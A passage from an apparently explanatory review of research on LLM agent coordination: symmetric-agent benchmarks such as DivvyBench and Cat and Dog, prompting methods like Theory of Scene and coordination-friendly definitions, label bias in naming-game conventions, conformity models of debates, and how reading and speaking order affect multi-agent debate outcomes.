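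Another approach is to have each agent predict its partner's next choice and respond to it. If both copies predict that the other will take the red ball, both may take the blue one and collide. Both may then predict blue and collide again on a third colour. With light targets, predictions were right only 34 per cent of the time on the first step and 31 per cent on later steps, when the agents could also see their partner's earlier choices. With heavy targets, predictions were right 92 per cent of the time, but agents already did well on those without making predictions.

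The table shows how often agents with each prompt completed an episode, in 150 episodes per setting. Aharon and colleagues used the "stands out" prompt to point models towards a focal point.

| Prompt | Light targets | Heavy targets | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Choose what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Predict the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
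| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

With general reasoning, the agents achieved 96.7 per cent success with heavy targets by both taking the first item on a shared list. Yuan and colleagues then reversed the list for one of the two agents and told both that their lists might be in different orders. The agents still took the first item, so success with heavy targets fell to zero and success with light targets rose to 94.7 per cent. With partner prediction, success with heavy targets fell similarly, from 86.7 to 1.3 per cent.

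### The Theory of Scene prompt

Theory of Scene, the prompt in the last row of the table, takes its name from theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think. It instructs the agent to reason from what both agents can see, without predicting the partner. The agent fills in five fields in order.

1. State: what the agent holds and which actions are possible, with no guesses about the other agent's intentions.
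2. Role: whether the agents are working on the same targets or each already has its own part of the job.
3. Task: whether each remaining target needs all the agents together, needs exactly one of them, or forms part of a sequence of stages.
4. Plan: the agent puts the targets in a "canonical order" and applies a rule. All agents take the first target that needs everyone, they divide the single-agent targets by role, and each works on its own stage of a sequence.
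5. Action: one move, which the agent copies from the list of legal moves.

In one episode, both agents saw four heavy balls listed before four light ones, and both reached for red, the first heavy ball. Once only orange, purple, pink and brown were left, the Leader took orange and the Follower took purple.

The gain over partner prediction, from 71.1 to 99.6 per cent on average, was largest in mixed episodes, where agents have to meet on some targets and split on others. With light targets alone, the prompt's 99.3 per cent is barely better than the 98 per cent that agents choosing evenly at random would reach, but agents given the prompt waste fewer steps, about 15 per cent compared with roughly 25 to 30 per cent for random choice.

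A test at temperature 0 explains why the role label failed earlier but succeeded here. The table shows success with light targets. Its figures for general instructions come only from the scenario with balls, while the other figures cover all three scenarios.

| How the prompt describes the two agents | General instructions | Theory of Scene |
|---|---|---|
| In the same words | 0% | 0.7% |
| As "A0" and "A1" | | 92.7% |
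| As "Leader" and "Follower" | 0% | 100% |

The agents need both different role labels and a rule that divides the balls by role to make different, compatible choices. Without the rule, both agents still favour the same ball, and without different labels, the rule cannot separate them because they have the same role. With heavy targets, Theory of Scene succeeded every time even when the descriptions were identical, because both agents could follow the same instruction.

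The roles "Leader" and "Follower" worked slightly better than two numbers, although they contain no more information. They may suggest more clearly who takes the first item. Yuan and colleagues' printed template for these roles also gives each agent its number, so those agents may have had both cues. Raising the temperature to 0.7 increased the numbered agents' score to 99.3 per cent, but increased the identically described agents' score to only 12.7 per cent.

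Agents using Theory of Scene still rely on arbitrary names and list positions, but it gives them a common way of doing so. When both agents saw the same list, they followed its order in 93.8 per cent of decisions. When one list was reversed, they mostly sorted the targets by name instead. Success remained at 99.3 per cent with light targets and 93.3 per cent with heavy ones, but fell to 83.3 per cent in mixed episodes. Sorting by name was easier in two of the three scenarios because the original lists were already in alphabetical order.

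Removing the step that classifies the targets lowered success in mixed episodes to 18 per cent, while removing the step about roles made almost no difference on DivvyBench. Yuan and colleagues also added the text of both steps to the prompt for predicting the partner. Success with light targets rose from 72.7 to 88.7 per cent, but success with heavy targets fell from 86.7 to 68.7 per cent because agents still acted on predictions that could differ.

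The prompt's categories closely match the benchmark's rules for light and heavy targets, so the 99.6 per cent result mostly shows that models can apply a suitable rule and is little evidence of whether they could invent one. The rule carries over to other models. Average success was at least 98 per cent with each of four open-weight models from three families, and 100 per cent when Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played with Gemma 4 26B. None of the four was a frontier model. GPT-5.6 Luna's high scores in the anti-coordination games of Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that stronger models may find such a rule unaided.

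The prompt also helped in a fishing game in which five agents share a stock that doubles each round, up to a limit of 100 tons. Fish stocks lasted for 99 per cent of the game on average, compared with 63 per cent when agents predicted each other. In the first round of one game, each agent caught 10 tons, and the total of 50 tons was exactly what the stock could replace. The agents all did the same thing and had no tie to break, so the improvement came from working out a fair share.

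### Cat and Dog

In Cat and Dog, the game with the animal and the lamp, the players already have different roles, but they lack a shared code. Alice, who sees the animal, can signal without losing points or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Bob's guess then earns 10 points if correct and loses 10 if wrong. Either player can also leave the game, which gives the pair 1 point if Alice leaves and 0.5 if Bob does.

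If Alice signals and Bob reads the signal correctly with probability p, they earn 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so Alice should signal only if p is above 0.75. With an unknown partner, "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so p is 0.5 and removing the wall is better.

Models often signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read the light in opposite ways. Gemini, as Alice, recognised that the choice was arbitrary, then treated "light on" as an action and matched it with the cat, the first-named animal. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the light for an active warning and guessed dog. Both explanations are reasonable enough, but the pair lost 10 points.

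When Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", GPT models became more careful, perhaps because "on" and "off" suggest a code and two colours don't. Two smaller models became less careful. One of them, Qwen3-14B, left the game more often as Alice, settling for 1 point instead of 5, and translating the whole description into German strengthened this tendency. Three other models kept sending uninformative signals under both changes. Renaming a signal can therefore remove one arbitrary association, but nobody can know in advance how a given model will respond to the new name.

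Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy cut its rate of removing the wall from about 75 per cent to 5 and made matters worse. A model told this has good reason to expect its partner to share its habits, but the information raises p above 0.75 only if the model already has a consistent code, and GPT-5.2 did not have one.

Newer models are not reliably more careful. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6 to 11 per cent of cases, depending on its reasoning effort. More reasoning raised the removal rate from 0 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and from 26 to 49 per cent for Grok 4.5. But it lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 to 0.9, because the model's answers more often relied on a convention that its partner didn't share.

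### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues proposed that developers who can't coordinate their agents in detail could put the same general principles in every agent's prompt. They call this text a coordination-friendly definition. The version they wrote by hand instructs the agent to reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different but equivalent signalling code would work as well, or whether two symmetric players could exchange roles, and rejects the action if either is true.

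Hayler and colleagues tested the definition in Cat and Dog by pairing Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination. Pairs of different models averaged 2.9 points without the definition. With it, every pair scored exactly 5, because Alice always removed the wall. Prompts with worked examples from three other games raised the average to 4.8, but individual pairs still scored from −1 to 7. These averages are rough, since each pair played only five games.

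The table shows self-play results for two models that chose their actions turn by turn. A failure is a game whose score falls to or below the threshold the researchers set for a serious breakdown.

| Game | Model | Score without → with definition | Failures without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 → 5.00 | 53% → 0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% |
| Ten-round version | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 → 50.0 | 4% → 0% |
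| | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 → −15.9 | 14% → 30% |
| | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 → −13.7 | 10% → 10% |

In the ten-round version, players learn the right answer after each round, so they can settle on a code early and earn 10 points a round from then on. The definition made them give up points for certainty in every round instead of relying on such a convention. This eliminated the failures but also cut Grok's score by nearly half.

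In Brittle Bridge, two agents cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collapse and 1 point for each turn. One agent has to go first, and it doesn't matter which. Under the definition, agents should reject any role assignment they could reverse, but a sensible crossing depends on such an assignment. Grok's average score improved because the bridge stopped collapsing, but failures doubled because each agent often waited for the other.

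The same difficulty arises in DivvyBench. When Yuan and colleagues tried the definition there, agents completed 57.3 per cent of episodes with light targets, 66.7 per cent of those with heavy targets and 36.0 per cent of mixed episodes. With general reasoning, agents had completed 96.7 per cent of episodes with heavy targets, where taking the first item on the list is arbitrary but works.

The results were also mixed when models wrote a complete program for both players and the researchers paired programs by different models. In Cat and Dog, the definition raised the average cross-play score from −0.5 to 4.5, while self-play fell from 9.8 to 5.5. A safe choice is therefore much better for an agent that plays with strangers, but worse for one that only plays with itself. In the small card game where all the programs had used alphabetical order successfully, the definition discouraged this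 shared convention and lowered the cross-play score from 9.5 to 7.1.

The definition can help agents ignore a misleading label. In another game, one lever has a payoff of 1.01 and a "big red arrow" marks a different lever. Without the definition, programs often disagreed on a lever, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one marked by the arrow in all six of its attempts. With it, they consistently chose the lever with the higher payoff.

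Hayler and colleagues also searched for better definitions automatically. They started with five short candidate definitions and had GPT-5.4 propose additions, deletions and rewordings over 20 rounds. To score a candidate, they had Grok 4.1 Fast independently write several programs for Cat and Dog and for Brittle Bridge. A critic revised each program to comply with the candidate, and the programs then played one another. A candidate survived if no other did at least as well in both games and better in one.

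The winning definition is a single sentence. It recommends actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and advises against actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's turn-by-turn play more than the handwritten definition did, even though the search had used only programs. Programs written by different models made modest gains with it when they played together, but programs written by the same model made none. Neither definition improved scores in a small version of Hanabi.

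### What each method does to the agents' symmetry

Some of these methods make agents rely less on arbitrary labels, while others give agents a common rule for using labels. The methods also differ in which kind of symmetry they preserve.

| Method | Effect on the use of labels | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Weakens every preference without supplying a rule | Keeps identical text |
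| "Leader" and "Follower" alone | Adds a label without a rule for using it | Breaks identical text |
| Predicting the partner | Neither reduces reliance nor supplies a rule | Adds no difference between prompts |
| Theory of Scene with roles | Supplies a rule for using roles, names and order | Breaks identical text |
| Fork order by philosopher number | Supplies a rule for using numbers | Gives agents different numbers |
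| Random waiting | Replaces labels with chance | Needs no difference between prompts |
| Random numbers that all agents see | Supplies a rule for using numbers that no agent owns permanently | Same distribution and outcome symmetry |
| Renaming or translating signals | Replaces one set of associations with another | Keeps any symmetry if both prompts change alike |
| Telling agents they are copies | Encourages reliance on habits without supplying a rule | Adds no difference between prompts |
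| Coordination-friendly definition | Reduces reliance on arbitrary labels and roles | Adds no difference between prompts |

If interchangeable agents have to make the same choice, an experimenter can put the same rule in both prompts word for word. The "culture" prompt that Aharon and colleagues tested could be used this way. If the agents have to make different choices reliably, the rule has to refer to something that can differ between them, either a role or a random draw. An experiment that assigns roles, even at random, tests whether agents can use a difference they are given, but it can't show that they would have created one themselves.

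Agents from different developers also need to agree on what a role means. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, two agents approach each other in a tunnel with room for only one in the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both assigned roles by direction of travel, which each agent can see, and both predicted that independently written programs would follow the same rule. But Claude's program made the agent heading right give way, while GPT-5.2's gave that agent priority. If Claude's program controls the agent heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the one heading left, both agents wait.

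## How small label preferences grow when many agents form a convention

Agents can arrive at a common rule through repeated play even when no prompt gives them one. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which a population has to settle on one of several names without a leader or a vote. In the version Ashery and colleagues used, each round has four steps.

1. A program picks two agents at random.
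2. Each agent privately chooses a name from the same pool of letters.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
4. Both agents add the two choices and the result to their memories, which appear in their next prompts. A full memory drops its oldest round.

In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters, each with a memory of five rounds. The prompts mentioned a partner but not a population. Populations of all four models tested (three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) still converged on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200 agents. Some letters won much more often than others, whereas interchangeable letters would have won about equally often. The favourites differed between models.

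### What the shuffle left in place

The order of the list cannot explain this, because the program reshuffled it for each agent at every interaction. A tendency to pick the first item would therefore not favour any particular letter.

A preference for the letter M persists when the order of the options is shuffled, because the label stays the same in every list and every memory. When two agents match on M by chance, both remember the success and then tend to play M with new partners.

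When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first move, and the populations converged on A. With the main pool of ten letters, which did not include A, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 still favoured some letters on the first move, but Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no measurable preference (p = 0.10 and 0.41 on a chi-squared test). Populations of these two models nevertheless settled on some letters more often than others.

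### A preference that appears only after a history

To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues reduced the pool to Q and M and recorded how Llama 3.1 70B responded to each possible short history. Its first moves were split almost evenly between the two letters. It nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. Averaged over the four possible histories, it chose M on 48.7 per cent of second moves.

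The bias became clear on the third move. Under equivariance, swapping Q and M throughout a history also swaps the probabilities of choosing them. In the table, X is the letter the agent chooses next and Y is the other letter, so the two columns would be equal for an agent without label bias.

| History of two rounds | Chooses X when X is M | Chooses X when X is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Played X and met Y, then played Y and met X | 84.8% | 45.1% |
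| Played Y and met Y, then played Y and met X | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played X and met X, twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Played Y and met X, then played X and met X | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The gap is largest in the first row, where the history gives the agent the least basis for choosing. The agent has tried each letter once and failed both times, and its partners have played each letter once. In the other rows, the agent mostly repeats a success and switches after a failure, as it did on the second move, whichever letter is involved. The same habit would lead to X in the first row, but the agent chooses X less than half the time when X is Q. The order of the rounds can't explain the gap either, because the two histories in each row differ only in the letters.

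The chance of choosing M, averaged evenly over these eight histories, is 56.3 per cent. The first row accounts for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50 per cent. Agents then meet M more often, succeed with it more often and repeat it, until the whole population uses it.

Testing agents with an empty memory can therefore miss a bias that decides the outcome. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) sent Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,000 prompts without a history and found that its choices among ten letters were close to uniform (p ≈ 0.83). They took this as a sign that later conventions would reflect interaction more than a preference for particular letters. The test rules out a strong preference on the first move, but not a preference like Llama's in the first row of the table.

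A better test swaps the two letters in every history and compares the answers before and after the swap. With two letters and a memory of up to five rounds, there are 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible histories. Apart from the empty one, they form 682 mirrored pairs, which is few enough to test them all.

Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The model had no initial preference between the two random six-character strings it was given, but a strong bias appeared by the second move. The effect therefore doesn't require instruction tuning.

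### How group size and connections change the winner

Flint and colleagues recorded four models' choice probabilities for every possible memory, then used them to simulate populations ranging from two agents to many thousands. They used eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short". The game gives the same reward for either word, but the words have meanings, so a preference between them could be a content preference as well as a label bias.

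Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" converged on "African" in 62.6 per cent of runs at the smallest of four population sizes, and in 72.0, 98.1 and 100 per cent at the next three. The size at which one word always won ranged from two agents for one word pair with Llama to about 10,000 for one with Qwen. In a small pilot, either word may therefore win even when a large population would always converge on the same one.

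In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can carry either word to victory. In a large group, these accidents average out. For a very large population, Flint and colleagues describe the change with

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The equation contains no chance events, so a population that starts with empty memories always follows the same path.

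A group can converge on a different word from the one a single agent prefers. A single Llama 3.1 70B agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Individual agents from all four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

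In these simulations any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the same agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. Populations had between 1,000 and 100,000 agents. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached consensus on every network, and in 40 of those the same word usually won on every network. The two exceptions were GPT-4o pairs. With the pair "he" and "she", "she" won every run in fully connected populations of 5,000 or more, but when each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 95 per cent of runs with 10,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The reversal grew stronger as the population grew, so small population size does not explain it.

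The network can also determine whether a convention forms. Large, fully connected Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old", but they always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, the populations again failed to agree. Fixed neighbours let local agreement build up, though they usually slow global agreement. Populations using Qwen's choice probabilities took up to 12 times as long to converge when each agent had four neighbours as when they were fully connected.

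Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the effect of memory also depends on the network. They used eight networks of 16 agents, in which each agent had three neighbours and a memory of two, five or ten rounds. With longer memories, decentralised networks settled more slowly and centralised ones settled faster. But the centralised networks often settled on several competing letters instead of agreeing on one.

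### Separating bias from conformity

Agents may agree because they influence one another or because they all prefer the same label. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, estimates the two effects separately. Each agent sits on a square grid and has the state "yes" or "no". The program repeatedly picks an agent, shows it the states of its four neighbours and asks which state it would like. If p is the probability of answering yes, the fitted model is

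ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2(h + J·k),

where k is the number of neighbours at yes minus the number at no. The constant h measures the preference for the word "yes", and J measures how far the agent follows its neighbours.

De Nobili tested three small open-weight models and found that h was much larger than J in all of them. At the lowest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B had h ≈ 2.8 and J ≈ 0.35. According to the formula, it would answer yes about 94 per cent of the time even if all four neighbours answered no. Phi-4 Mini barely responded to its neighbours. De Nobili calls this consensus by shared preference, as opposed to deliberation.

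De Nobili also swapped yes and no throughout half the runs. This is a shared shuffle, so it balances the two states over many runs without reducing agreement within any one run. The estimate of h identifies the bias.

The ratio of h to J, which is 8 for Llama, exaggerates the imbalance, because four neighbours in agreement together contribute 4J = 1.4, or half of h. Weak conformity is also not surprising, because the prompt, unlike the one in the naming game, gave agents no reason to match. De Nobili notes that changes in wording can alter the balance dramatically.

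Using a single value of h also assumes that an agent's preference for a label doesn't depend on what it has seen, which may be false. In the naming game, Llama 3.1 70B leaned slightly towards Q after one mismatch, switching from M to Q 99.5 per cent of the time and from Q to M 95.1 per cent of the time, but it leaned strongly towards M after two. Experimenters who fit the model with a single h should therefore compare its predictions with the agent's choices in each state before relying on h.

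De Nobili suggests that agreement is good evidence for an answer only when conformity is at least as strong as bias. But agents that copy one another do not provide independent evidence, so a low h rules out bias as the reason they agree without showing that they have a good reason to agree.

### The threshold for a biased consensus in debates

Conformity matters more in a debate, where the agents read each other's answers and revise. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models a debate between two options with no right answer. Let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. Apart from random variation, which is larger in small groups, the next round follows

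m(next) = tanh[(λ·z·m + b) / T].

Here λ is the strength of conformity, z is the number of other agents each agent reads, b is the initial bias, and T is the sampling temperature. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

The critical quantity is λz/T. When it is below about 1, disagreement can persist, although conformity still amplifies the bias. Above about 1, a small majority attracts more agents each round until nearly all agree. Suppose b/T = 0.05, so that an agent on its own chooses the first option 52.5 per cent of the time. The equation then gives the following final shares for a large group that starts near an even split:

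| λz/T | Share choosing the first option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% |
| 0.8 | about 61% |
| 1.5 | about 94% |

The initial bias influences which option wins, but it does not set the threshold. If the bias is weak and the group is small, random variation can produce an early majority for the other option, and conformity can then preserve that majority. The change is gradual in debates with only a few agents, so there is no exact temperature at which bias suddenly appears.

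Okawa tested the prediction by having agents choose between the symbols O and I, with a controlled bias added to the probability of one symbol. At low temperatures, even weak biases led to near-total agreement, while higher temperatures prevented it. In a more realistic task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios. At low temperatures, their initial preference for American shares became a consensus within one or two rounds of debate.

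Lowering the temperature strengthens each agent's response to the others, but it also makes each agent follow its own preference more consistently, even without a debate. Experimenters need to compare the last round with the first to tell these effects apart. The distinction matters especially for the GPT models, because Okawa's fitted values of λ for them were negative in a task about gender stereotypes. With a negative λ, the equation has no conformity threshold, so something else must explain any near-total agreement, perhaps the agents' own preferences becoming more certain.

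The equation suggests three remedies: raising the temperature, showing each agent fewer answers, and mixing different models. In groups of three copies of one model, m ended between −0.7 and 0.5 across the range of biases tested, compared with −0.5 to 0.2 in groups of three different models. Experiments that require copies of one model can't use mixing, but the other two remedies keep the agents interchangeable.

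A higher temperature can speed up agreement. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a naming game in which a listener answers yes or no to a proposed word. Phi-3 14B populations settled faster at a temperature of 2.0 than at 0.05, because at the low temperature the agents accumulated long lists of words and seldom discarded any.

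### Did the models memorise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that conventions in these populations may not arise spontaneously. The models' training data probably includes the literature on coordination games, so the agents could be reproducing known results. To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models its rules, ten times each, and asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a success and how play would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted convergence.

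Barrie and Törnberg also argue that convergence is trivial because the simulation code makes agents discard their other names after a match. This objection does not apply to the later work by Flint and colleagues. Their simulated agents remember the last five rounds, successful or not, do not discard names after a match, and still converge in nearly every case.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) respond to the main objection. They asked models whether they faced one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. The models advised finding a successful choice and sticking to it. If agents in a population did so rigidly, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree on one. They also point out that an agent can recognise a coordination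 game without knowing which letter should win, and that the favoured letters vary between models.

Another argument in the reply is that a small group of agents committed to a different letter can overturn an established convention. This shows that the agents respond to the letters their partners play and are not following a fixed script. They could still be using a memorised strategy, because an agent that has learned to play whatever its recent partners played would also switch. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that a rule of this kind predicted their agents' choices well. A stronger example is that some Llama 3.1 populations switched from an established letter to the other one without any committed agents. A rule that treats both letters alike would not explain this.

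Barrie and Törnberg's questions show that models can recognise the game when asked, but not that this recognition guides their choices during play. The reply shows that knowledge of the game cannot explain the whole pattern, though the agents may still have used it to work out their strategy. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a real concern and that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model already knows. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that the models cannot have seen, and doubt that disguising the names with unusual characters would be enough.

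The dispute matters more for claims that models form conventions as people do than for the measurement of label bias. A memorised strategy for coordination games could explain why a population agrees, but it would not explain a preference for M over Q. The gap between 84.8 and 45.1 per cent is therefore a label bias regardless of how the agents learned to play.

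## How reading order and speaking order shape a debate

In a debate, agents read one another's arguments as well as one another's choices, and order can affect the outcome in two ways. Reading order is the sequence in which an agent sees answers that its peers wrote independently, so changing it does not change their wording. Speaking order is the sequence in which the agents write. Changing it can change what they write, because every agent after the first has already read another agent's answer.

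Suppose three copies of a model would answer a question with X, Y and Z if each worked alone. When they take simultaneous turns, one round of debate goes like this.

1. Each copy writes its answer without seeing the others.
2. The program pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's next prompt, in some order.
3. All three copies revise at the same time, and the program counts their votes.

When they take turns one after another, the round is different.

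1. The first copy writes X.
2. The second copy reads X before it answers. It may write Y, or it may agree with X.
3. The third copy reads both messages before it answers, and the program counts the votes.

If the second copy agrees with X, the answer Y never enters the debate. With a different speaking order, X might have been left out instead.

### Rearranging finished answers

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, studied reading order in debates where all agents answer at the same time. In their main tests, ten copies of a model answered alone, read one another's answers and revised once. In the fixed order, each agent kept its position throughout, and in the random order, the program assigned positions at random. The "truth first" order put agents with correct answers at the start of the list, and "truth last" put them at the end. The example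 prompt introduces every answer with the same words, so agent names cannot explain a position's advantage.

Truth last gave the best results. The table shows accuracy for six of the 27 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Truth last | Ordered by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, shapes | 28.8% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 28.4% |
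| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, logic | 86.8% | 76.0% | 89.6% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, shapes | 74.0% | 65.2% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic | 82.4% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| qwen-plus, logic | 92.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

The abstract gives the largest gain as 22 per cent, but the full results include gains of 22.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 24.4 points for the small DeepSeek model. Stronger models gained much less. One sentence in the paper gives truth first as the best order, but this is evidently a slip, because the next paragraph and all the reported accuracies show that truth last did best.

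Truth last is useful for measuring how much a group's accuracy can depend on the position of the correct answers. It requires knowing those answers in advance, so it cannot be used as a method in practice.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on three logic puzzles, about cars, fruit and books. For each puzzle, they collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-7B and added them to the debate one at a time. They measured accuracy over 50 runs at each step.

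| Puzzle | 40 correct answers | 40 incorrect added after them | 40 incorrect answers | 40 correct added after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Fruit | 100% | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| Books | 98% | 2% | 2% | 78% |

The complete lists contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, but swapping the order of the two blocks nearly reversed the result. Adding just 7 to 12 incorrect answers after the 40 correct ones brought accuracy below 50 per cent. When correct and incorrect answers alternated, ending with an incorrect one, accuracy on the three puzzles was 56, 44 and 14 per cent. This sample is too small to estimate the typical size of the effect, but it shows that reading order can outweigh everything else in the list.

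### Why equal averages can hide an order effect

The fixed and random orders produced about the same average accuracy, but that is not enough to conclude that order does harm only when someone sorts the answers by correctness.

Suppose two agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other, and the group always adopts the answer it reads last. Exactly one agent is right on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of questions, and on those questions the order determines whether the group is right. Accuracy is still 60 per cent under either a fixed or a random order, because the last agent is right 60 per cent of the time. Always putting the correct answer last when the agents disagree would raise accuracy to 84 per cent, and always putting it first would lower it to 36 per cent. An experimenter who doesn't know the correct answers can detect the effect only by reordering the same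 answers and measuring the flip rate, which is how often the group's verdict changes.

Zhang and colleagues did find a difference between fixed and random orders in how far the agents agreed. They measured the entropy of the revised answers,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of agents that give answer i. Entropy is 0 when all agents agree and 1 when they split evenly between two answers. It was lower under the fixed order than under the random one. One possible explanation is that a fixed order gives nearly all the agents the same final answer to read, while separate random orders would pull them towards different answers. This would resemble the gap between a shared and an independent shuffle. It works only if the random order differed between agents, which the published description doesn't settle.

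### Ordering answers by agreement

When the correct answer is unknown, Zhang and colleagues use agreement among the agents instead. After each round, their program scores each agent by how many others gave the same answer, then sorts the agents from lowest score to highest. If five of ten agents answer B, three answer A and two answer C, the next prompt lists the C answers first, then A, then B.

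Reordering the debate raised accuracy over ordinary debate by up to 9.6 points, but about half the gains were below 1.5 points. In at least five of the 27 combinations, a majority vote among independent answers did better than the reordered debate. The method gives extra weight to the answer that is already most common, so it helps when a vote would have been right anyway and strengthens the error when the majority is wrong.

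Reordering may help partly by limiting the accuracy lost through debate. For the small DeepSeek model on logic puzzles, debate lowered accuracy from the vote's 86.8 per cent to 76.0, and reordering brought it back to 85.2. The method also needs a fairly large group to identify a reliable majority. In four tests that varied the group's size, it changed accuracy by −1.2 to +2.8 points with three agents and by +1.6 to +9.6 points with ten.

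### Speaking in turn

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found the opposite advantage in debates where agents take turns. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, which was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and a majority of their last answers decided the result. Only the first agent's first message was independent. The researchers tested ten pairs of models on about 200 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks, once with the strong agent first and once with it last.

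To measure influence, they also asked each model every question alone. Let a_S be the strong model's answer alone, a_W the weak model's, and a_F the team's final answer. Then

influence of the strong agent = (number of questions where a_F = a_S) / (number where a_S ≠ a_W and a_F is one of the two).

Both counts include only questions on which the models initially disagreed and the team ended with one of their two answers. About 45 per cent of questions met both conditions.

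When the strong agent spoke first instead of last, its influence rose from 58.8 to 79.8 per cent and the team's accuracy rose from 66.4 to 68.8 per cent. The effect on influence looks very reliable, because it appeared in all 40 combinations of model pair and benchmark. The effect on accuracy was less regular. Putting the strong agent first raised accuracy in 30 combinations, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in two.

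The difference in influence was largest on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it rose from 45 to 81 per cent. The effect of order shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra point by which the strong model's accuracy exceeded the weak model's when each answered alone.

One SuperGPQA question asks what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Answering alone, the strong model correctly chose the shaft's diameter. When it spoke after two weak agents that had both chosen the key's thickness, it agreed with them in its first message, and the correct answer never appeared in the debate.

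An agent can switch its answer before it has written any argument. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), researchers interrupted agents that had just read a peer's message to make them answer immediately. The forced answer could already match the new answer the agent would give after reasoning. A late speaker's written explanation may therefore justify a change that reading alone had produced.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes the larger pattern as an information cascade, in which each agent treats earlier agreement as evidence. In its data, large models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected under 0.1 per cent of errors, as the first agent's decision passed unchanged to the later agents. Capable models may agree without reading one another, so high agreement alone is weak evidence of a cascade. Comparing their answers with and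 without the earlier messages, as Xu and colleagues did, separates the two explanations.

### Making the last speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues then kept the strong agent last and tried to restore its influence with personality prompts based on agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. The low-agreeableness prompt told an agent to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. The high-agreeableness prompt told it to accommodate others and favour compromise. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with the same speaking order and no personality prompt.

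| Prompt | Strong agent's influence | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
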